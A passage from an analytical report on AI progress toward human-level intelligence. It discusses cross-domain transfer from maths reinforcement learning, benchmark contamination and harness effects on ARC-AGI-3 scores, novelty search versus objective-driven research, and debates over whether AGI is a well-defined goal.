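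Krakauer reports a bigger change over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. This would fit growing specialisation, but the later group had only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm it statistically.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

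One direct test is to train a model on a single subject and measure how its performance on other subjects changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model, only on maths problems. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each problem and training made the attempts with correct answers more likely. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.

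After reinforcement learning, the model improved on all eight non-maths benchmarks, including coding, science and answering questions about a conversation. Training it instead to imitate the larger model's full reasoning improved its maths and science but reduced its score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they compared more than 20 existing models. This is quite good evidence that gains in maths can spread to other tasks with the right training method.

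A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same starting model and Huan and colleagues' set of maths problems, but got less encouraging results for reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues, before → after | Cheng and colleagues, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
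| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| Spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The model learned less maths the second time, so it had less to transfer to other tasks. This explains part of the difference, but not why the model got worse at following instructions and spotting made-up answers.

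The planning scores are a reason for caution about the larger gains. Both teams started with the same model, but before their training it scored 10.7 per cent in Huan and colleagues' tests and 54.3 per cent in Cheng and colleagues'. The teams must have asked the questions or marked the answers differently. Most of Huan and colleagues' 55-point gain therefore probably did not come from better planning. Cheng and colleagues' 12-point gain seems a better estimate.

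Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model improved on eight of their 14 benchmarks outside maths and got worse on the other six. They also trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same problems, and it improved on four and got worse on ten. Gemma is a weaker test because it gained only two to four points on the standard maths benchmarks and fell slightly on another. Still, nobody could have predicted from the maths scores alone which other abilities would improve.

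Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. On one coding problem, the model used three approaches in 16 attempts before training on maths, and a binary search in all 16 attempts afterwards. Over 240 questions, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about one response in eight used an approach that had not appeared in the earlier samples.

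A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this can help on one task and do harm on another. If training on one problem multiplies the odds of choosing a certain strategy by f, then on a new problem

new odds = old odds × f^c

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose that there are two strategies, the model starts by choosing each half the time, and training multiplies the odds of the first by 9. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the odds go up by √9, or 3, so the model chooses the first strategy 75 per cent of the time. If only that strategy works on the new problem, and the model always carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If only the other strategy works, it falls to 25 per cent.

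Similarly, in *Gym-V* (2026), a set of visual tasks for training AI agents, a model did slightly worse at the number puzzle 2048 after training on a game about crossing a frozen lake. The paper attributes the drop to default strategies that work in one game but are wrong in another.

Changing preferences can also make a model more reliable without extending what it can do. On the 2024 competition problems, training raised the share that Cheng and colleagues' model solved on the first try from 16 to 33 per cent and lowered the share it solved within 1,024 tries from 90 to 83 per cent. But on BoxNet, a task the model rarely solved before training, success rose from 4 to 10 per cent with one try and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. So this kind of training sometimes does extend what a model can do, at least within any realistic number of attempts.

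In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on each of four subjects separately. The logic problems involved working out who was lying, and the puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
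| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's maths almost as much as training on maths did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of maths before the experiment, and that almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had learned. If so, the result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Logic and puzzles were probably rarer in that earlier training, and to improve at them the model needed practice on the subject itself.

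The nine-point gain on the science test is poor evidence that the model learned any science. The test was multiple choice with four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent. The untrained model got only about 10 per cent, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Training on maths raised its score to 19.6 per cent, which is still worse than guessing.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained on science and then maths scored 25.4 per cent in science, compared with 38.3 per cent for one trained on science alone and 40.8 per cent for one trained on maths and then science. Someone who tested only one order could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether training on one subject helps with the other.

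All of these experiments used small models and fairly short training on one subject at a time. The leading companies train much larger models on many subjects together, so gains might spread further in those models. Epoch AI points out that training on ordinary web text once produced models that beat specialised systems at many language tasks. But the experiments show that a gain in maths is not enough to assume a gain elsewhere. A lab that wants to claim general progress from a gain in maths should test the model on tasks it was not trained on, and check that it could already answer in the required form before training.

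### Contamination and saturation

Those checks depend on benchmarks that measure what they are supposed to. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination (test questions that appear in training data) in many widely used tests, and recommend private questions or new ones every month. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles secret for this reason and, according to its *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) report, announces record scores only on task sets it has not made public.

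Contamination can exaggerate progress without changing which model looks best. If it adds ten points to every new model's score, the new models keep their order, but their improvement over last year's models looks ten points bigger. In Zhu's work on a price index that uses benchmark scores, removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination moved the index but hardly changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998). Someone measuring the distance to human-level AI therefore cannot ignore contamination, though a buyer who only wants the best model may be able to.

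Saturation causes the opposite problem by hiding progress. Once most new models score above 95 per cent on a benchmark, large improvements in ability may barely raise their scores. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Zhu cites a 2026 study that found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were already saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

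Even benchmarks built to resist this have not lasted long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent on it that November, according to ARC Prize's results. The organisers are working on a fourth version, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

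A system can score high on one of these tests without being general. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several much larger general models have scored lower on ARC Prize's own list, although the two lists use different sets of puzzles.

### Two scores for one model

Changing the software around a model can affect its score as much as changing the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 99.9 per cent with another. The benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a model can solve every game and still score below 100 per cent if it takes too many actions. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

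According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

OpenAI had noticed the effect a few weeks earlier with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is convincing, since most people would also struggle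 with a game if they forgot their plan after every move.

The two headline figures for Astra also come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the harness kept Astra's reasoning, switching between the low and maximum settings made hardly any difference. When the harness didn't keep the reasoning, Astra did much better at the maximum setting, perhaps because it had to rebuild its understanding of the game repeatedly. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

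The 62.7 per cent therefore measures how well Astra learns an unfamiliar game when it has almost no memory beyond its own visible notes. Every company's model plays under the same conditions, so this is the better figure for comparing models. The 99.9 per cent measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. This seems the better figure for judging how close a system is to human-level AI, because people would use the model with those features switched on. ARC Prize now reports both, although it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard harness.

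The choice can even change which model is ahead. These are results from late 2026:

| Model | Best score listed | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Some harnesses help with only one test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the ARC competitions, built around an open model that Frieder compressed to run on modest hardware. The system tests ideas about each game in short bursts and records confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. It scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single part. Keeping good notes would help with many kinds of work, but some of those choices may be useful only for ARC puzzles.

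The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers. This distinction is sensible because a gain from a general setting should carry over to other long tasks, and so can reasonably count as progress by the whole system.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra's result disproved this, which is more informative than another high score on a familiar kind of test. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI.

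### Tests of paid work

Benchmarks based on paid work seem closer to what Nilsson wanted from his employment test. Zhu examined four: GDPval, which covers professional tasks; a test of command-line work; and two tests of multi-step tool use. If they measured something that academic tests miss, they should have formed a separate group in the correlations, but they did not, at least under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

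Zhu also predicted each model's result on one of these benchmarks from the other eleven in the set. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the differences between models. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 per cent, so the average misses a little of the structure in the scores, although the advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. The eleven included the other work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier than it would have been from academic tests alone.

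This could mean that general ability matters in office work as well as in exams. It could also mean that a professional task becomes much like any other test once it has clear instructions and a marking scheme. Zhu's data cannot separate these explanations, because they include no independent measure of how well the models do in real jobs. He also cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53 per cent came with any evidence that they measure the ability they are said to measure (construct validity).

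Tests closer to a particular job may be somewhat more useful. Zhu describes a study of ten models in which benchmarks for specific occupations usually predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did.

In an October 2026 article about Astra, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for it, although the company defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. OpenAI did publish other scores for practical tasks. AGI Society lists 57.9 per cent on a newer version of the command-line test and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. These scores are well below Astra's near-perfect result on very hard maths, though the practical tests may be harder.

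### Mathematics and simple games

AI has also done mathematics outside any benchmark. Faisal mentions two results from 2026: OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The organisers of the ARC Prize think both proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. If they are right, a model that is very good at maths should also be good at learning unfamiliar games.

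GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a reason to doubt that benchmark gains reflect general ability. OpenAI reports that the model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness partly explains the low score. But even with OpenAI's changes to the harness, Sol's score on the public games was about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

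Astra closed that gap in September, but its scores don't show whether better maths contributed. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra helped to formalise and check it. Several systems can have an impressive combined record even if no single system has all of those abilities.

Sol's record fits the training experiments fairly well. Huan and colleagues note that maths has become a popular proxy for general reasoning because the problems are clearly stated and the answers are easy to check. Anyone who judged Sol's general reasoning by its maths would have expected it to do better in a simple puzzle game than it did.

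## Is it better to aim at the distant goal or at nearer problems?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that great achievements do not come from doggedly measuring progress towards an ambitious objective. The steps towards such a goal often look nothing like it, so whole fields go wrong when they reward work for resembling the goal and pass over the steps they need.

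The book's chapter *Case Study 2* (2015) applies this to human-level AI. Researchers follow their own sense of progress towards that goal, and judge papers for publication by whether they improve performance or meet theoretical aims. Stanley and Lehman suggest criteria that do not refer to an objective, which is nearly the opposite of McCarthy's advice.

In *The Trap of the Objective*, an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, Stanley gives the example of vacuum tubes. The first electronic computers ran on them, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build a computer. Stanley thinks that if somebody in 1850 had told a roomful of brilliant scientists to forget tubes and build a computer, we would have neither. However, the engineers who later built those computers chose tubes because they wanted a computer. Having that goal helped them see what tubes were good for, even though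 it would not have helped anyone invent the tube.

### How novelty search works

Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where a couple of thousand people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the software vary them. He was breeding an alien face that another user had made when its eyes slid down and began to look like wheels. From there he could steer it towards a reasonable picture of a car. He would never have started from an alien face if he had wanted a car. When his group checked the site's records, they found that nearly all the best pictures had a history like this. They also had a program breed pictures towards a chosen target by rewarding resemblance, but the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations.

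Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, turned this into an algorithm. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs, scores each by how near it comes to the goal, and breeds from the best with small random changes. Novelty search breeds from the candidates that behave least like anything it has seen. The score for a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

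where the d's measure how much x differs from its k nearest neighbours, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier novel behaviours.

Suppose k is 3, the behaviour is the place where a robot stops, and the differences are squared distances. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, 1, 1 and 2 units from its neighbours, scores (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 10, 12 and 15 units from its neighbours, scores (100 + 144 + 225) / 3, or about 156. The position of the exit does not affect the score. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can stop when one has.

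Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that detected walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. The ordinary version scored robots by their straight-line distance from the exit at the end of the run, with closer robots scoring higher. Both mazes had dead ends near the exit where a robot could score well and get stuck, and in the hard maze a robot had to move far away from the exit before it could reach it. A third version chose parents at random. All the versions used the same settings except for how they chose parents.

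| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

(A later passage of the paper gives four successes instead of three for closeness on the hard maze, too small a difference to matter.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and the ordinary version about 56,000. The researchers also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. The robot walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds with controllers from novelty search, and 2.88 metres with controllers from a version that rewarded distance.

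The hard maze is the worrying case for McCarthy's standard, because closeness to the goal was no better a guide than chance. Researchers can work with rough estimates of what human-level AI will need if the errors are random. But in a deceptive problem, the estimates are systematically too high for dead ends and too low for the steps that lead around them.

### Do results from mazes carry over to research?

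The experiment tested one measure of closeness to the exit, and it was a poor one. If the robots had scored points for their distance from the exit along the corridors, the scoring would not have led them into dead ends. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using a misleading measure than against having a goal. Lehman and Stanley can reply that nobody can measure distance along the corridors without already knowing the route, and that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to find a good measure. This reply is strong for human-level AI, because nobody knows the route to it. But researchers can change their measure when they notice they are stuck, whereas the robots' scoring rule stayed the same throughout the experiment.

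Novelty search also needed about 35,000 attempts on average in the runs that solved the hard maze. A computer can easily make that many attempts, but no field of research can fund 35,000 projects in the hope that one succeeds.

I think the third row of the table, where the maze has two walls removed, is the best guide to research. A robot rewarded for novelty could earn points forever by wandering off in slightly different directions, and it learned nothing about the maze. Research is more like the open maze than the closed one because people can always try new things that lead nowhere. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, so this result doesn't support McCarthy's position either.

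Stanley replies that people pursue what interests them rather than chasing novelty blindly, and that a trained researcher's sense of what is interesting draws on decades of experience. This is plausible, but the maze experiments do not test it, because the robots had no such sense. It also means that the distant goal still influences what researchers pursue, since someone who hopes for human-level AI will find some results interesting for that reason.

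A more cautious way to get past a dead end is to set a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that someone must know the right steps in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Other researchers have since solved deceptive problems by splitting the objective into parts, without deliberately keeping the population of candidate solutions varied. So intermediate goals can work, at least when the objective divides neatly.

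In 2011, Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to infer that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective. They suggested using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary objective to refine it. They cite a 2009 replication of the maze results in which rewarding novelty alone was fastest, but also rewarding closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions. Stanley tells O'Shaughnessy that he does not reject all objectives and wants some resources to go to work without one. He is asking for less than Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want many specific goals in place of AGI.

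### Fruit flies and elephants

McCarthy thought researchers should work on "toy problems" that would reveal how intelligence works, rather than on human-level AI directly. *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989) compares these problems to the fruit flies (*Drosophila*) used in genetics. Elephants are more useful than flies, but geneticists experiment on flies because they can keep a thousand in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. The elephants in this analogy are the problems of industrial or military importance that people often advised AI researchers to work on.

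In his 2004 slides, McCarthy matched such problems to the abilities they were meant to reveal. For creative problem solving, he chose the mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle that has no practical use but separates insight from search. The task is to remove two opposite corners from an 8 × 8 board and cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program can search through arrangements for a very long time, but a person may notice that the task is impossible, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour.

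The best-known fruit fly for AI research was chess, which the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod proposed in 1965. McCarthy was disappointed with how it turned out. Weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he compared computer chess in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) to what genetics would have become if everyone in the field had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

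He noted that early chess programs had considered only the promising moves and had ruled out a move when a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Later programs dropped both methods because raw computing power won more games. Programs also never learned to split a board into regions, as people do. He imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as usual but programs could not search deeply. He proposed holding tournaments with severe limits on computing, so that only better ideas could win.

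Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains that the field went along with competitive computer chess because the game had numerical ratings and regular tournaments, which let programs show steady, measurable progress when much of AI could not. The winning method was minimax, in which a program looks several moves ahead, assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself, and works back to the best move now. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, whereas human players, according to research Ensmenger cites, rarely look more than a move or two ahead.

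A near goal can mislead researchers just as a distant one can. Chess programmers achieved their goal of beating the world champion, but Ensmenger concludes that the work produced little fundamental theory. He blames the reliance on minimax more than the game itself. Kasparov later defended chess in a similar way. After DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself the game, he wrote that chess was still useful for studying cognition, even though machines dominated it.

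Fruit flies also had a drawback in genetics. Ensmenger notes that their success helped the study of how traits pass between generations to flourish, while researchers neglected embryology.

### What makes a good challenge problem?

In 2005, Paul Cohen, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, called the Turing test a goal and not a test, because researchers whose program fails it learn as little as a job applicant who gets a standard rejection letter. He wanted researchers to work on problems slightly out of reach, with clear scoring that shows what went wrong. Entry should be cheap, and each year's entrants should be able to build on the previous year's technology.

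His model was robot football. The organisers had a fifty-year goal of beating the human world champions and changed the rules each year to move towards it, but entrants only had to win that year's match. The first tabletop games used a ping-pong table so that nobody had to build a pitch, and people without robots could enter a simulated league.

Cohen's more controversial advice was to accept poor performance but insist on breadth. He proposed a challenge in which a program writes a five-page report on any subject, and he preferred bad reports on everything to excellent ones on a few topics. He applied the same standard to games, calling a program that played any two-person strategy game badly "a good start" and one that played chess brilliantly "history".

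Cohen called this a developmental strategy, because children do many things badly and improve at all of them. The usual alternative is to divide and conquer, solving each part of a problem separately. He suspected that if the football organisers had done that, starting with contests in vision, navigation and control, they would still be waiting for a full match. He accepted that divide and conquer had worked in many sciences and that his own strategy was largely untested.

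McCarthy's toy problems mostly belong to the first tradition, since each isolates one mechanism. The history of language models supports Cohen's view on breadth. GPT-3 attempted many written tasks and did plenty of them badly, and its successors can write a passable five-page report on almost anything. However, the design of all these models came from work on a single task.

### The Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer as a better way to translate. The leading systems read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. This made training slow, and it was hard for the network to connect words that were far apart. In a Transformer, every word can draw on every other word directly:

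Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers, and stacks them into the tables Q, K and V. It compares the word's query with every key, divides the results by √d (d is the length of a key) to keep the numbers manageable, and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The word's new representation is the weighted average of the values, and no step of this calculation is specific to translation.

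An older, word-by-word layer needs 50 sequential steps to process a 50-word sentence, while an attention layer processes all the words at once. The attention layer also does less computation on short sentences. If n is the number of words and w is the size of each word's representation, its computation grows with n² × w, compared with n × w² for the word-by-word layer. With 50 words and the paper's w of 512, the attention layer does about a tenth as much computation.

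The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the previous best. BLEU measures, on a scale up to 100, how far a translation's words and phrases overlap with those in human translations. A smaller version also beat the old record, scoring 27.3 with about a twenty-third of the training computation used by the previous record holder. Vaswani and colleagues had some interest in generality, since they then tested the design on analysing English grammar, where it also did well.

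The translation score had been a good guide for years. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) lists how much each change to an earlier system raised the score, and attention added the most, 2.8 points. Following the score led researchers towards the mechanism that mattered. This is evidence against giving up objectives, at least near ones.

Translation also had several of Cohen's practical virtues. In 2005 he noticed that the field became more productive once computers could score translations automatically, sometimes every day. The field was fairly cheap to enter, because Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight graphics chips, and the smaller version took only 12 hours. But translation was a useful commercial product, so by McCarthy's comparison it was an elephant. Someone applying his standard in 2016 could easily have passed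 over this work, though they could also have defended it, because Bar-Hillel had argued that good translation requires knowledge of the world.

### The labs that aimed at general intelligence

OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals about six months after its founding. The first was a measure of progress, based on how well an agent could do what its user wanted in a wide range of environments. The others were a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that understood language well enough to carry out complex instructions, and a single agent that could solve many different games. Besides solving these problems, OpenAI hoped to find general learning algorithms, and it expected progress on any project to help the others.

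OpenAI's language goal led most directly to its later models. In 2016 it said that promising algorithms already existed for tasks such as translation, but that conversation and following instructions would need new ones. In 2018 it trained a Transformer to predict text and called it GPT, short for generative pre-trained Transformer. The Transformer came from Google's work on translation, which strongly supports Stanley's argument. Yet OpenAI quickly used the design for something much broader than translation, probably in part because it was looking for general methods.

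For its games goal, OpenAI released Universe, a platform with more than a thousand games. MIT Technology Review quotes the hope that an algorithm that mastered them could be applied to robotics and language. OpenAI's best-known game system, Five, played only Dota 2. A decade later, a model descended from the language work learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so the transfer ran mainly from language to games. There was some transfer from games to language, because OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for Five and for its early instruction-following language models. The household robot contributed much less to those models.

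DeepMind, founded in 2010 to build general intelligence, also began with games, and OpenAI named DeepMind's work as an inspiration. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaStar were remarkable, but each played only one game. Meanwhile, other teams at Google, which owned DeepMind, developed the Transformer while working on translation.

OpenAI deserves only moderate credit for including language in its list of goals. The four goals covered language, robots and games, which make up a large part of AI, so the list would look just as far-sighted if household robots had come first. OpenAI also set aside a significant share of its research for new ideas, especially ones that did not fit its current views. That part of the plan is close to what Stanley recommends.

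### What would a fair test look like?

These cases show that a narrow problem can produce a general method, and that a lab with a distant goal can make good use of it. They can't show which approach works better, because people chose the cases after learning how they turned out. Such accounts usually leave out the translation papers that led nowhere and the small companies that aimed at general intelligence and closed.

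The number of people on each side matters too. Suppose that 95 per cent of researchers work on nearer problems and 5 per cent aim at human-level AI, and that the second group is three times as productive per person. The first group would still produce 95 / (95 + 15), or 86 per cent, of the breakthroughs. So McCarthy could be right about how to choose a project even if most of the important ideas came from work on nearer problems.

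A proper experiment would randomly assign teams to a distant goal or to nearer problems. In the hard maze, 40 runs of each method were enough because the difference was so large. If 10 per cent of teams with a distant goal made a breakthrough and 5 per cent of the others did, researchers would need about 435 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In the history of AI, there are only a handful of labs to compare, and they chose their own goals and borrowed freely from one another.

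## Is human-level AI too vague or too narrow to be a goal?

A distant goal can only guide research if people know roughly what it is. When the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published McCarthy's paper in 2007, it printed a reply directly after it by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale. McDermott (2007), in *Level-headed*, wrote that he did not believe human-level intelligence was a well-defined goal. As researchers learned more about thinking and computation, he expected them to keep changing the milestones in ways nobody could predict, and to change their minds about how much past achievements were worth. (One library record adds Eugene Charniak as an author, but the dblp computer science bibliography lists McDermott alone.)

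The milestones have changed. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test that year and that this "barely made the news". McCarthy was already complaining in the 1970s that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works.

Researchers can change milestones without changing their goal, and reaching a milestone that falls short of the goal doesn't show that there is no goal. They dropped chess as a milestone because they learned from Deep Blue that a narrow program could win at it. The Turing test is harder to explain this way, because Turing proposed it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. People who dismiss the test now that a machine has passed may be changing their goal.

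McDermott also thought that getting a computer to solve brain teasers as well as the average scientist would be fun but parochial, because it overlooked the part language plays in everything people do. He was optimistic that researchers would eventually work language out, though they would need new ideas. His emphasis on language was good advice in 2007, since the most general systems of the next two decades grew out of work on language. It also counts against his main complaint, because he ranked language above puzzles by comparing what people can do with what computers lacked. McCarthy wanted researchers to use the goal of human-level AI in this way, and McDermott did so without a definition of it.

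### Goals without sharp edges

McCarthy never seems to have worried much about defining human-level AI exactly, and his work on approximate concepts suggests why. He developed it for computers, but we can apply it to his own goal. His example was Mount Everest, which has no exact edge, although people have definitely climbed it and McCarthy said he had definitely never set foot on it. He thought defining such a concept precisely was a waste of time, because different attempts would give different answers.

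The philosophers Bittner and Smith explain how a vague name can still support definite claims. Many slightly different lumps of rock could count as Mount Everest. They all include the summit and differ only in which parts of the foothills they include. Someone who reached the summit therefore climbed Everest, whichever of these boundaries we use.

Similarly, the vagueness of "human-level AI" does no harm to a claim that is true on every reasonable definition. For example, Deep Blue was not human-level AI on any of them, because it could only play chess. The same test works for research projects. Suppose three projects cost the same and are equally likely to succeed. The table gives invented probabilities that human-level AI needs each project's result, under three of the definitions from the start of the report.

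| Project | Nilsson's employment test | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Robot hands | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A better board-game player | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Memory ranks above board games in every column, so a funder can choose between them without settling the definition of human-level AI. The choice between memory and robot hands depends on the definition, because Nilsson counted dishwashing and Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills. A funder can check whether the definition would change the decision before arguing about it.

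The comparison with Everest is imperfect because climbers there agree which way is up, whereas definitions of human-level AI can point in different directions. This matters more as the goal gets closer. A climber might be equally far from two peaks that are 10 kilometres apart. From 100 kilometres away, the directions to the peaks differ by about 6 degrees, so the climber can set off without choosing one. From 10 kilometres away, they differ by 60 degrees. In the 1990s, researchers would have worked on common sense and learning under nearly any definition. A lab whose models already have plenty of common sense may have to choose between dexterity and office work, and that choice depends on the definition.

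In *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy wrote that all concepts are approximate if we look closely enough, but some are precise enough for a given purpose. For example, his weight on the scales was precise enough for medical advice. We can say that squashing a mosquito harms it, but not what would be good for it over a whole year. "Human-level AI" may likewise be precise enough for choosing a research topic but much too vague for a contract that pays out when somebody builds it.

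McCarthy also distinguished two ways of making a concept more exact. A child who can barely tell lemons from other yellow fruit can improve by learning more, because lemons are a real species with facts to discover. An accountant can learn the current rules for taxable income, but beyond a certain point the courts have to decide what counts, and there is no true version for economists to discover. McCarthy warned that people who refine a concept in incompatible ways can argue fruitlessly about whose version is closer to the truth.

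Defining human-level AI involves both discovery and decision. Researchers learned something about chess from Deep Blue that they could not have learned by voting. Whether dishwashing should count is a decision that no experiment will settle. McDermott's changing milestones are harmless when they come from learning, but they cause trouble when people present a decision about the goal as a discovery.

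### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about important concepts, such as privacy and fairness. But they object to making AGI the goal of the whole field, because they think doing so worsens six existing problems, which they call traps.

The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper on the traps, gives an example in a piece of his own, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). In a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, the definition of AGI shifted from doing basically anything a person could do at a computer, only better, to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and then to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last description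 fits a calculator.

Vague goals can also make bad science worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a claim that a model had shown "imagination" because it could connect particular objects with a wider visual scene, though nobody had checked whether this had much to do with human imagination. They also say that AI researchers often present exploratory work as though it had tested a prediction, without having said beforehand what would count as failure. Salvaggio compares this to building a bridge, where bearing the weight shows that the engineers succeeded but doesn't show that bridges understand gravity.

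Some people fall into the trap of presuming value-neutrality, treating a choice about values as a technical matter. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. A measure of intelligence, like a measure of health, favours some things over others, and people may disagree about which things it should favour.

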